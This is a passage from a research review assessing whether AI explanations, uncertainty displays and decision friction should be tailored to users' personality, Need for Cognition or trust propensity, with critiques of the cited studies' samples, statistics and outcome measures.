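Pias and colleagues conclude that designers should not give explanations to people with high neuroticism and low comfort with technology. This doesn't follow, because their measure combines agreement with right and wrong labels. If the explanations made these people more doubtful about the 12 wrong labels in particular, removing the explanations would increase overreliance. The empty explanation also had about the same effect as the meaningful one (0.15 points for each point of neuroticism), so the extra text probably put neurotic people off regardless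 of its content.

A more demanding outcome is complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. It requires people to accept enough good advice and reject enough bad advice, so it is much closer to calibration than agreement is. In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, Farmer and Ho (2025) used a geography-guessing task and found that openness and experience interacted with the form of the explanation in producing complementarity. They suggest tailoring explanations on this basis, but that would be justified only by a crossover, where different forms work best for different users, and an interaction alone doesn't establish one.

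### Why the results conflict

Small samples are part of the answer. A study of 149 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.23 between a trait and an outcome, and would often miss weaker ones. Detecting modest interactions takes far more people than any of these studies with a known sample size had, and interactions that reach significance in small samples are likely to be overestimated. Khadar and colleagues' small sample was also limited to people who got at least half the machine-learning questions right, which left out those who might have struggled most with the chart.

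Short personality tests make weak effects harder to find. If half the variation in a short test's scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as about 0.21. In a study of 149 people, this reduces the chance of detecting it from about 96% to 74%. Nimmo and colleagues may have missed one or two effects for this reason, but Khadar and colleagues used a longer test and got much the same result in their main analysis. Pias and colleagues did find effects with a ten-item test and with a single question about comfort with technology.

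Most of the positive results are also about as strong as one would expect if researchers had run many tests and a few had come out significant by chance. Nimmo and colleagues tested five personality traits against four outcomes. With 20 tests, one significant result would be expected by chance, and they found two, both for openness (p = 0.026 and p = 0.041). Their result for age is much stronger, at p = 0.005 in the same model.

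Results can also depend on which aspect of a characteristic researchers measure. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of charts showing how an AI reached its output. The explanations raised trust more among people who often used AI, and this result held after correction for multiple tests. Yet their effects were larger among people who had less experience with tools for explaining AI. A designer who tailored explanations to "experience with AI" could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether that meant how often people used AI or how familiar they were with tools for explaining it.

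Khadar and colleagues think the task matters most. In their reading, user characteristics tend to make a difference when an explanation only tells people about a system, such as why a music app recommended a song, but researchers usually find little effect when people have to use the explanation to make a decision. Cau and Spano similarly suggest that difficulty plays a role, with Need for Cognition mattering in simple, low-stakes tasks but not when everyone is struggling with 11 unfamiliar attributes of a loan application.

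Both ideas are plausible, but neither fits all the evidence. Cau and Spano describe two studies of music recommendations by Millecamp and colleagues. In the first, explanations made people with low Need for Cognition more confident about their playlists and people with high Need for Cognition less confident. In the second, Need for Cognition had no effect on how people perceived the explanations. The task was much the same, though people had to open the explanations themselves in the first study and always saw them in the second. The task also can't explain why two papers that used the loan data got different results. One found no overall difference by Need for Cognition on that data, while in the other the data contributed to a crossover.

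The choice of outcome explains more of the disagreement. Trust, confidence, perceived understanding and agreement do not show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases, so the traits that predict these outcomes could easily be useless for improving calibration.

| Study | Outcome | Does it distinguish good from bad reliance? | Did user characteristics matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimmo and colleagues | Understanding, trust and engagement | No | Age and openness, for actual understanding |
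| Khadar and colleagues | Trust and confidence | No | Several did, in exploratory models |
| Khadar and colleagues | Errors of reliance | Yes, but combines both errors | Hardly at all |
| Cau and Spano, loans | Accuracy of decisions | Only indirectly | No |
| Cau and Spano, loans and hiring | Acceptance of wrong, low-confidence advice | Yes, for overreliance | Need for Cognition, in 133 decisions |
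| Pias and colleagues | Agreement with the AI | No | Neuroticism and comfort with technology |
| Farmer and Ho | Complementarity | Only indirectly | Openness and experience |
| *Can AI Help Explain AI?* | Perceived understanding and trust | No | Experience and education |

Khadar and colleagues' study is the best evidence that it matters which outcome is measured, because it shows the same split within one group of people doing one task. Participants' characteristics predicted how they felt about the AI, at least in the flexible models, but hardly predicted how they used its advice. Some of this gap must come from noise in the scores based on eight decisions. But a designer who saw only the trust ratings would have thought personality was a promising basis for tailoring.

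### Is personalised explanation a "rabbit hole"?

Nimmo and colleagues suspect that researchers study user characteristics partly because it is easy. Recruitment platforms supply people's ages and genders for free, and a short questionnaire measures their personality. When an explanation works for some people and not for others, researchers can conveniently attribute the difference to a trait. Each paper on one trait then encourages papers on others, and researchers may take general advice that explanations should suit their users as support for this whole line of research.

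Nimmo and colleagues also raise practical objections. Few people will fill in a long questionnaire for a system they use once, so a profile is worth building only for systems people use repeatedly. And even where a characteristic matters, as age did, designers don't know what to do about it. They would rather start with larger differences between groups of users, such as data scientists, specialists in the field where the AI is used, and regulators, who may need entirely different information.

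Khadar and colleagues began with similar results but argue that the field has a measurement problem, because a single session with an artificial task is a poor way to learn how a person uses explanations. They want common benchmarks, studies that follow people over time, and records of what people do with explanations. They also noticed that experience mattered more often than personality. This supports Nimmo and colleagues, because experience changes with use and a profile based on it would soon be out of date.

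The noise in the reliance scores gives the measurement argument some support, but that argument can excuse any null result, since no questionnaire or task is perfect. For now, Nimmo and colleagues have the better case on the Big Five. Researchers have found scattered effects, mostly on trust and agreement, but no solid evidence that a Big Five trait changes which explanation leads people to rely on an AI more appropriately. The case against tailoring to trust propensity is weaker because hardly anyone has studied it. Neither Nimmo and colleagues nor Khadar and colleagues measured it, although it is the trait most obviously connected to reliance.

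A better moderation study would record overreliance and underreliance separately and collect many more decisions from each person. In Khadar and colleagues' study, the share of answers that people changed had a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with about 0.17 if everyone had been equally likely to change each answer. This implies that only about 36% of the variation reflected real differences between people. To raise that to 80%, each person would have to make about 56 decisions of the same kind instead of eight. The session would be long but feasible, since Nimmo and colleagues gave people up to 100 comments to check in 20 minutes.

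## What happened when explanations were fitted to users' traits?

Very few researchers have chosen or written explanations to suit people's measured traits and then tested the result. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) knew of only two earlier attempts. Hostetter and colleagues gave students one-sentence explanations that matched whether they cared more about learning or about efficiency, and found that this improved learning. The other attempt concerned music recommendations. Bahel and colleagues' own experiment deserves the closest look because it tested a rule from an earlier experiment with the same software.

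### A tutor that explains its hints

The software, called the ACSP applet, teaches university students an algorithm for problems such as timetabling, where many choices have to be compatible. Students run the algorithm on a diagram, either step by step or automatically. The program compares what they do with the habits of 110 earlier students. If they behave like the ones who learned little, for example by resetting the problem over and over, it shows a hint suggesting a change.

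In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) added a button to each hint. The button opened six pages of text and diagrams explaining why the student had received the hint and how the program had chosen it. Of the 72 students who took part, 25 did well enough that the program never gave them a hint. Among the rest, 30 had the button and 17 did not.

The explanations increased trust but not learning. The 24 students who opened them trusted the hints more, and found them more helpful, than the students without the button did. But they achieved 49% of the possible improvement between the tests before and after, compared with 45% for students without the button, a difference well within chance (p = 0.7). The trust comparison may overstate the explanations' effect, because it leaves out the six students who had the button and never pressed it. Some of those six said they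 hadn't wanted the hints, and the group without the button presumably included similar people.

Conati and colleagues then checked 11 user characteristics, including Need for Cognition and the Big Five. Two results led to the tailoring rule:

- Students with low Need for Cognition spent less time looking at the explanations (p = 0.008).
- Students low in conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations than without them, while highly conscientious students tended to learn more without them (p = 0.035).

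Conati and colleagues suggest that conscientious students follow a hint even without an explanation, while others need a reason to. They conclude that the program should actively present explanations to students who score low on both traits, since these students would gain from explanations but tend to ignore them.

The result for conscientiousness is a crossover, so it could justify tailoring, but the evidence for it is weak. If none of the 11 characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.035 is

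1 − 0.965¹¹ ≈ 32%

Conati and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they tested but not for the number of student characteristics. They also had few students to whom the rule applies. If the two traits are unrelated, only about six of the 24 students who opened the explanations would fall below the median on both.

Their strongest interaction was with reading ability. Explanations made the hints less confusing for good readers and more confusing for poor ones (p = 0.0016). This fits the pattern in education research, since reading ability matters directly to the task. But the obvious remedy is to cut the text, which good readers might like too.

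### The redesigned explanations

Bahel and colleagues made two changes for students who were low in both traits. The first page of the explanation opened automatically beside the hint. If a student tried to close it within 27 seconds, a box appeared that described the value of reading explanations and asked whether they still wanted to leave. The researchers chose 27 seconds because it was the median time students with high Need for Cognition had spent on the explanations in the first experiment.

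The researchers recruited only students who scored below the median on both traits, which ruled out about 70% of their potential participants. Sixteen students used the original explanations, and 20 used the new version and received at least one hint.

| | Original explanations | Redesigned explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who went beyond the first page | 3 of 16 | 14 of 20 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
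| Share of possible improvement achieved | 20% | 70% |

Students with the redesigned version also rated their understanding of why they were getting hints higher. The automatic opening seems to account for most of the redesign's effect. Ten students saw the box that asked them to stay, and seven of them dismissed it. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on the explanations, so the box was prompting students who had already read them. Interest also faded. On the first hint, all but one student looked at the page for at least five seconds, but from the fourth hint on nobody looked for longer than that.

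The improvement in learning is suspiciously large, at 2.9 standard deviations. In the first experiment, showing explanations at all made a difference of only about 0.1. The students spent about 27 extra seconds reading per hint. If they received as many hints as the students in the first experiment, who averaged 2.6, they read for a little over a minute longer in a session of up to two and a half hours. And the explanations covered how the program picks its hints, not the algorithm the students were trying to learn.

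Bahel and colleagues report that students who looked at the explanations for longer also learned more, with a correlation of 0.5. But they calculated this across both groups together. The groups differed greatly in both reading time and learning, so the combined data would show a correlation even if reading made no difference within either group. The two students in the original group who read by far the most learned very little.

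Even if the result is right, it doesn't show that anyone needed to measure traits. Bahel and colleagues compared a new design with an old one among students of the same type, none of whom scored high on either trait, and no student saw a deliberately mismatched version. If highly conscientious students also learn more when the page opens by itself, everyone should get the new version. The main reason to expect otherwise is the uncertain crossover in the first experiment.

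The researchers didn't measure reliance on wrong advice either. In an earlier test, the program classified students as high or low learners correctly 84% of the time, so it must sometimes give hints to students who don't need them. Good explanations would help those students notice the mistake and ignore the hint, rather than just persuade them to follow it. Students felt they understood the hints better, but that doesn't show whether the explanations helped in this way. According to earlier work cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), explanations can improve understanding without changing reliance at all.

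A working version would also have to identify users who are low in both traits. Bahel and colleagues used questionnaires but hope to infer traits from how people use the program. *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, an overview of this research by Conati, Verbert and colleagues, reports mixed early results. Students' actions in the tutor predicted whether they were conscientious with 85% accuracy after about two minutes. Eye-tracking data from a music recommender predicted Need for Cognition with only 67% accuracy, and only after the user had almost finished. In the earlier invented forced-pause example, sorting 67% of users correctly would produce less than a fifth of the possible gain.

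### Music recommendations

Much of the original case for fitting explanations to traits came from research on recommender systems. Conati, Verbert and colleagues cite a study by Kouki and colleagues in which people generally preferred explanations about the recommended item to explanations about other people's tastes, but how much they liked the second kind varied with neuroticism. They also describe *To Explain or not to Explain* (Millecamp, Htun and colleagues, 2019), in which 71 people each made one playlist with explanations and one without. This was the first of the two music experiments with conflicting results on Need for Cognition.

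In *Knowing me, knowing you*, Millecamp, Conati and Verbert (2022) studied Need for Cognition, openness and musical sophistication. For each characteristic, they designed one explanation for people who score low and another for people who score high. They then ran a separate study of each characteristic, in which every participant tried both the explanation meant for them and the one meant for people at the other end of the scale. The tutoring experiment did not include this comparison.

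The most general recommendation from this research was to show everyone the explanations up front, for all the songs at once. The tailored advice adjusted that design. People with low Need for Cognition should be able to hide the explanations, people who know little about music should get brief ones that need no expertise, and people low in openness should get ones with fewer parts.

These findings describe what people prefer. Reliance on wrong advice is rarely a problem with music, because there is no correct answer to which song belongs on a relaxing playlist. A listener who trusts a bad recommendation notices right away and loses only a few minutes.

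Language models have since made it much easier to write different explanations for different people. Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Personality-Aware Explanations for Music Recommendations Using Generative AI*, had ChatGPT write 50-word explanations for recommending a song, each as if for someone with a particular Big Five trait. The version for conscientious people described a song's meticulous structure and how it would promote focus. A sixth version, the control, described only features such as rhythm and instruments.

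Each of the 348 participants saw six recommendations, one in each style, with the song titles and artists hidden. They picked one to listen to and rated all six. The plain description of the song's features was the most popular choice. The style for conscientious people did worst, with an average quality rating of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for the plain description.

Alves and colleagues did not match explanations to readers' own personalities, despite the phrase "personality-aware explanations" in their title, and they leave that for future research. Because their experiment had no matched or mismatched groups, it can't show whether conscientious people like the conscientious style. It does show that some styles are better than others on average, which is a reason to look for a good single design first. Alves and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which tailoring explanations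 to people's tastes, rather than their traits, brought no clear benefit. In one, tailoring had no measurable effect on how people perceived the explanations, and in the other, neutral explanations did particularly well.

When the researchers asked for explanations suited to neurotic people, ChatGPT wrote about comfort and relief, using words that psychologists associate with low neuroticism. A designer who wants a different text for each trait therefore can't assume that the model's text will match the trait requested. The text for neurotic people was popular, perhaps because many people use music to manage their moods, but its popularity doesn't show whether it suits neurotic people in particular.

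### A game with six players

Li, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Exploring Personality-Driven Personalization in XAI*, used people's personalities to choose explanations. They gave 11 people a 20-question Big Five test and asked them to rank three formats: a decision tree, a written explanation and a diagram of the relevant factors. They then trained a small neural network to predict the rankings from the test answers. They report how closely the network fitted those 11 people's rankings, but not whether it could predict anyone else's.

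The rankings are hard to interpret because each format always came with the same loan application. People saw the written explanation with the high-risk applicant, the diagram with the medium-risk one and the decision tree with the low-risk one. Someone who liked the decision tree may have liked it only because it came with the easy case.

Six new people then played a navigation game. At each of three checkpoints, they chose between three paths with advice from an AI. Three players got explanations in their preferred format and three in their least preferred format. The first group followed the advice in 7 of 9 choices (78%) and the second in 4 of 9 (44%). The first group also reported slightly more trust.

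Each player made three of the 18 choices, so the choices weren't independent. Even if they had been, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.33, Fisher's exact test). If we compare players instead of choices, a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.1, however different the groups are, because there are only 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three. Six participants are enough to show that a game runs smoothly and that players understand it, but too few to show that matching works.

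The outcome measure also had a problem that a bigger sample would not have fixed. Li and colleagues designed the game so that all three paths took 15 minutes on average, and told players that the AI was right one time in three, which is no better than guessing. This was meant to leave trust as the only reason to follow the advice, but it also means that following the advice more often is not a success. A player who ignored the AI would still match a random recommendation about three times in nine. Players with the least preferred format matched it four times, which is close to how sensible people would act if the advice were worthless. If the difference between the groups is real, the preferred format led people to follow uninformative advice more often.

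### Whose personality?

Some research on personality and explanations concerns the AI's personality instead of the user's. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026), 140 older adults followed a storyboard about a man and his voice assistant, Robin, which reminded him of routine tasks or warned him of emergencies and explained why. The researchers made Robin high or low in either agreeableness or extraversion. They did not fit Robin's manner to the participants' traits, so the experiment doesn't test tailoring to the user. It also doesn't measure reliance on wrong advice, because participants only judged how the assistant came across to them.

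The results can still help a designer decide what to vary. Participants generally preferred the agreeable Robin, whatever information its explanation drew on, but the kind of evidence they wanted changed with the situation. Explanations that cited live information from the home, rather than Arthur's past conversations, were especially helpful in emergencies. An assistant can choose its evidence according to whether it is giving a reminder or raising an alarm, which requires no information about the user's personality.

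Mathur and colleagues also summarise earlier research in which users' own traits affected which assistants they liked. Agreeable users were especially fond of agreeable assistants, but users in general disliked disagreeable ones. Extraverted users preferred extraverted assistants, while introverted users had no matching preference for introverted ones. In both cases the trait moderated users' preferences but did not reverse them, so a designer could give everyone the same friendly assistant and lose little.

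### Liking an explanation and using it well

Most of these researchers judged whether the explanations worked by whether people liked, trusted or followed them. This is reasonable for a music app, whose purpose is to please people, but it is a poor guide for a diagnostic AI.

The two most developed attempts at tailoring led to opposite recommendations for the same trait. *Knowing me, knowing you* recommends letting people with low Need for Cognition hide explanations. Bahel and colleagues opened explanations automatically for people with low Need for Cognition and questioned them when they tried to leave. Both approaches make sense, since people who dislike effort would rather skip an explanation, but a student who skips one may miss something. The tasks also differ, but a designer who knows only that a user scores low on this trait must first decide whether the aim is to please or teach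 the user before choosing an approach.

Students in Bahel and colleagues' study also tended to find the redesigned explanations more distracting and confusing than the originals, even though they learned more with them. But the differences were not statistically significant, and the ratings of the original explanations came only from the seven students who had chosen to open one. Those students were probably the most likely to enjoy the explanations.

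The music experiment shows how an explanation's wording can change people's opinion of a recommendation without telling them anything reliable about it. The songs were equally suitable on average across all six explanation styles, but when Alves and colleagues asked people how well each recommendation matched their taste, the average rating ranged from 3.91 for the conscientious style to 4.16 for the style about comfort and relief. A designer who chose the highest-rated style would therefore raise users' opinion of the recommendations without improving the recommendations themselves.

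Explanations that satisfy users can also make them less accurate on factual questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with the help of a language model that was sometimes wrong. They found its answers more satisfying when it explained them, whether or not the answers were right. When the model was right and cited no sources, the explanation raised their accuracy to 78%. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy to 17%. The explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. An explanation fitted to a user's personality could easily increase that willingness further, because it would satisfy them even more.

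Persuasive explanations have a similar problem. In the experiment described in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), language-model explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but judge less well when to do so. The explanations did not clearly improve people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched their performance. People who saw persuasive explanations were less likely to outperform the AI than those who saw a neutral explanation or only the prediction.

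None of these three experiments fitted explanations to individual users. The best direct evidence on fitting explanations to people's preferences comes from *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025). One version of an AI assistant gave each person the type of explanation they liked most. Another balanced each person's preferences against how well they performed the task with each type. People whose assistant considered only their preferences followed bad advice significantly more often (p = 0.02) and took more unnecessary steps (p = 0.04).

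The same experiment also compared tailored explanations with giving everyone the best single type, a comparison the trait studies lack. The researchers already knew that explanations in words were the best single type for this task, so a third version of the assistant gave everyone those. The balanced version beat explanations chosen at random, but it was not significantly different from words for everyone on either performance or preference. A small study could miss a modest difference. Still, the balanced version had no detectable advantage even though it used data on how each person had performed with different explanations, which should be a better guide than a personality questionnaire.

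## Should uncertainty displays depend on a user's propensity to trust?

Designers could also tailor uncertainty displays to users' propensity to trust. People who score high would see more about the system's uncertainty, error rate and limits, and people who score low would see more evidence that it works. With a diagnostic AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases, Adler's screen might show that 20 in 100 diagnoses are wrong, and Brandt's that 80 in 100 are right.

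Researchers who study security robots have similarly suggested reminding operators that a robot is a fallible machine if they readily see it as a teammate, and telling operators more about what it can compute if they have a low opinion of robots.

Tailoring uncertainty displays to users' propensity to trust assumes that a propensity score predicts how people will rely on this particular system and that the display changes that reliance. It also assumes that the change improves their decisions, so that Adler rejects more of the bad diagnoses, not just more diagnoses overall, and Brandt accepts more of the good ones.

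### How much trust is too much?

A designer would also have to decide which scores count as too trusting. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, proposed cut-offs for the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate nine statements from 1 to 5. They surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about biometric payments. Respondents watched a short video about the technology, filled in the questionnaire, and chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely".

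Beltrão and colleagues merged neighbouring descriptions until the groups' average scores differed reliably, which left four groups. They treated the most trusting group as possibly overtrusting and the least trusting as possibly undertrusting, and set the boundaries using the confidence intervals around those two groups' averages.

| Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 2.30 or below | Undertrust |
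| 2.31 to 3.60 | Adequate |
| 3.61 or above | Overtrust |

These cut-offs would sort individuals poorly. In the facial-recognition survey, the most trusting group averaged 3.68, barely above the upper cut-off. If scores within each group are roughly normally distributed, the published figures imply that the cut-offs would classify about 45% of that group as having adequate trust, and about one in six people in the moderate-trust group as overtrusting.

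The questionnaire also combines quite different beliefs. Only two of its statements are about how well the system does its job. The rest are about whether it is risky, whether it acts in the user's interest, and whether regulation protects the user. Imagine a doctor who gives an AI full marks for competence, strongly agrees that using it is risky, and is neutral about everything else. The risk items are reverse-scored, so her result is

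(5 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 5 × 3) ÷ 9 = 3.0

This is well inside the adequate range, even if she accepts every diagnosis. The statements also name a specific system, so what Beltrão and colleagues call trust propensity is closer to a first impression of that system than to a general disposition.

A more basic problem is that the surveys contained no information about accuracy, because respondents were judging hypothetical systems. Suppose a doctor scores 3.8 and expects an AI to be right 85% of the time. She underestimates it by 10 points if it is actually right 95% of the time and overestimates it by 25 if it is right 60% of the time, but she counts as overtrusting under the cut-offs in both cases. If her own judgement is right 80% of the time, always deferring to the 95% system would improve her results, and a screen full of warnings could easily do harm. Always deferring to the 60% system would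 make her results worse.

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* also says that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how the system performs. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues instead that researchers learn more by judging the balance between trust and capability than by measuring it objectively. One of its examples of poor calibration is distrust of an automated car that drives safely and obeys the law. But someone can only judge that distrust to be poorly calibrated if they already know how well the car drives.

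Beltrão and colleagues accept much of this. They offer the ranges as a starting point for interpretation, say that the extreme answers are not direct signs of behaviour, and warn against generalising from two similar technologies. The scale might still help identify a group of users whose expectations deserve a closer look, but designers can't use it to choose which display to give them.

### Does propensity predict reliance?

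In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, 418 people in the UK answered the three questions on trust propensity, then learned about an AI system and each rated 15 of its predictions. Each extra point of propensity on a five-point scale was associated with about 9 points more trust (rescaled to 0–100) on a general questionnaire after the task. The difference was only about 3 points for trust in individual predictions, and less than 2 for people's estimates of how accurate the predictions were.

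Propensity to trust therefore mattered less when participants were asked about a specific prediction, which is what users rely on. The participants didn't make any diagnoses, so the experiment can't show whether trusting people would have accepted more of the wrong predictions.

Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, measured behaviour, but only in 30 young men. The men rated their trust in automation and in other people, then used a driving simulator with full automation, no automation, and semi-automation that they had to monitor. Their initial trust in automation did not reliably predict how their monitoring, hazard detection or reaction times differed between the two automated modes. None of the correlations was stronger than 0.34. This is weak evidence against a link, because a study of 30 people would miss a true correlation of 0.34 more than half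 the time.

Men who trusted other people more had less initial trust in automation (r = −0.42), yet they reacted more slowly when the car was semi-automated (p = 0.035). Tang and colleagues call such drivers "wary but complacent" and think they need an adaptive interface. The study had few drivers and many measures, so this could be chance. If the result is real, a designer would reassure these drivers after measuring their trust in automation but warn them after measuring their trust in people.

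### Does showing doubt make people more careful?

Ventura and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether showing people an AI's limits improves calibration. They randomly assigned each person to one of five introductions. One group saw no example predictions. Three other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

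The last group rated their trust in the individual predictions at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples, though we might expect them to be the most wary. They also thought the predictions were more accurate. Perhaps the disclosure made the system's designers seem honest, or the extra detail made people feel they understood the system. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites earlier research in which robots that acknowledged uncertainty and displayed social cues earned more trust than equivalent robots that did neither. A screen designed to make Adler cautious could therefore make him more trusting.

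The effect on calibration was less clear. Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust in the predictions with six measures of the AI's performance, and found a significant difference between these two groups on only three. The cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust matched performance, while the introductions added about 3%. Some of this gap arises because several of the performance measures depended on the cases. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a warning at the start to improve calibration much.

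The experiment also doesn't show whether the warning affected trusting people differently. Ventura and colleagues used propensity to trust only as a control variable when they compared the introductions, and they report no test of it as a moderator. Studies commonly treat differences between people this way. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), for example, used people's experience with robots as a covariate when analyzing how transparency affected trust.

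The skin-lesion data are public, so someone could still test whether the warning's effect on trust depends on a user's propensity to trust. The test would reliably detect only a large difference, because the two groups that differed had roughly 84 people each. For an 80% chance of detection, the warning's effect would have to differ by about 10 points between people one standard deviation above the average propensity and people one standard deviation below it. The warning's average effect was only about 6 points.

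Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested showing uncertainty alongside each answer, whereas the skin-lesion warnings came before the task. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch, together with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the most uncertain words.

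| Uncertainty display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% |
| One figure for the answer | 77% | 55% |
| A figure for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% |
| Shading on words | 89% | 57% |

Only the shading significantly changed how often people agreed with the model, raising agreement from 67% to 73%. People accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and their accuracy did not improve. Their signal-detection threshold, c, fell from about −0.5 to −0.7, while d′, their ability to tell right answers from wrong, was about 0.9 without the shading and 1.0 with it. Marking the doubtful words might therefore help Brandt, but it would make Adler even more likely to accept whatever he saw.

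People who saw uncertainty figures for each reasoning step clicked on the model's sources for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information. They also searched the web less often and were less confident in their own answers. Some seem to have treated the figures as a substitute for checking.

Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test what current models produce, so they did not correct the model's uncertainty figures. More accurate figures might have worked better. They didn't measure trust propensity or personality, so the study can't show who benefits from which display. Some people found that the shaded words helped them decide what to check, while others called the shading "visual noise", which suggests that users differ. But those reactions could come from eyesight or reading habits as easily as from a disposition to trust.

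In other settings, information about uncertainty can reduce trust. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* cites many studies in which greater transparency increased trust in automation, but notes that trust may fall when the system reveals how uncertain it is. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), some participants received help in judging whether an AI's stated confidence was too high or too low. When the AI was overconfident, this help lowered the average rating of trust in its predictions from 5.2 to 4.4, which is what a designer would want for Adler. But the help also reduced trust when the AI was underconfident. Such an AI is right more often than its stated confidence suggests, so a sceptical user who learned this should have trusted its predictions more.

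### Tests with robots and cars

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment with a simulated security robot. 118 students travelled through a virtual town and rated the robot's judgements of whether 24 street scenes were dangerous. The robot justified its judgements to half of the students with physical evidence, such as an X-ray image of a weapon, and to the other half with psychological evidence, such as agitated speech.

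Average trust was about the same whether the robot used psychological or physical evidence. But students who had said beforehand that they would be confident in robots that judge people's emotions and intentions trusted the robot more than other students did when it used psychological evidence (r = 0.42), though not when it used physical evidence (r = −0.10). So a disposition moderated the effect of the randomly assigned displays.

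This study doesn't directly test whether uncertainty displays should depend on a user's propensity to trust, because both versions gave reasons to believe the robot and neither showed more doubt than the other. The students never learned whether the robot was right, so we can't tell which of them trusted it too much. The disposition that mattered was also quite specific, since high expectations of automation in general had almost no correlation with trust in the robot (−0.07).

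Another result from this experiment suggests that showing an AI's uncertainty to people who expect a lot from machines could backfire. Students who believed that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all trusted the robot less (r = −0.27). A person with this belief might accept everything from an AI that seems flawless, then give up on it after seeing a 20% error rate, in which case Adler would end up like Brandt rather than more discerning.

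Research on automated driving gives some support to tailoring displays, though not to tailoring uncertainty displays to users' propensity to trust. Hartwich, Hollander and colleagues, in *Improving Passenger Experience and Trust in Automated Vehicles Through User-Adaptive HMIs*, found that displays of information about the car affected passengers' experience differently across user groups, and concluded that permanently showing full information should not be the standard for everyone. Initial trust is a plausible basis for such groups, since Hartwich, Schmidt and colleagues, in *In the Passenger Seat*, note that people perceive automated driving differently depending on how much they trust it at first. But passengers in a highly automated car mostly have no advice to accept or reject. Making the ride more pleasant for nervous passengers may justify a tailored display, but it is a different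 aim from calibrating their trust.

No published experiment appears to have assigned uncertainty displays according to users' trust propensity and then measured whether those users relied on the system in the right cases.

### One display for trusting and sceptical users

Such an experiment would need to compare the tailored displays with a good display shown to everyone. The obvious candidate is a confidence figure for each case, which, if accurate, would help users decide which answers to doubt. A general error rate wouldn't help with this because it is the same for every case.

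Suppose an AI is right in 96% of one half of its cases and 64% of the other half, which averages 80%. Two doctors would each be right in 75% of either half without help. The trusting doctor always follows the AI and is right 80% of the time, while the sceptical one ignores it and stays at 75%. If a general warning makes the trusting doctor fall back on her own judgement in a random quarter of cases, her accuracy drops slightly, to 78.75%. Now suppose both doctors see the AI's confidence for each case, follow it when the figure is 96%, and use their own judgement when it is 64%. Then both reach

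(96% + 75%) ÷ 2 = 85.5%

The same display is best for both doctors, though the sceptical one gains about twice as much as the trusting one. There is some evidence that such displays work. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* cites a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated information about a system's confidence improved both calibration and users' performance.

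The case for tailoring is that real people may not use the confidence figure so sensibly. A trusting doctor might accept the AI's answer even when its confidence is 64%, and a sceptical one might not believe a figure of 96%. A designer could highlight low figures for the first doctor and show the second how often answers marked 96% have been right. But one addition would appear with low figures and the other with high ones, so the designer could give both to everyone. The designer would need to measure users' propensity to trust only if one of the additions did harm, for example if highlighting low figures made sceptical doctors doubt the high ones too.

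## Should friction depend on how much a user likes to think?

A pause before the "accept" button only helps if people use it to think. Such friction might therefore help people high in Need for Cognition, who already enjoy thinking, more than people who would rather not think.

### Three kinds of friction

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. In the other cases, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

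Some versions of the interface showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away, sometimes with the AI's confidence. Three others added friction:

- **On demand:** people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people gave their own answer first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

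Friction reduced overreliance. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time without friction and 48% with it (d = 0.36). The three friction designs did not differ significantly. With friction, people also found the right ingredient more often in these cases (27% instead of 8%). But people who worked without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so friction undid a little under half of the harm from the bad advice.

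It did not make people more accurate overall. Across all the questions, they picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with friction and 56% without. Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so accuracy on those was about

Without friction: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

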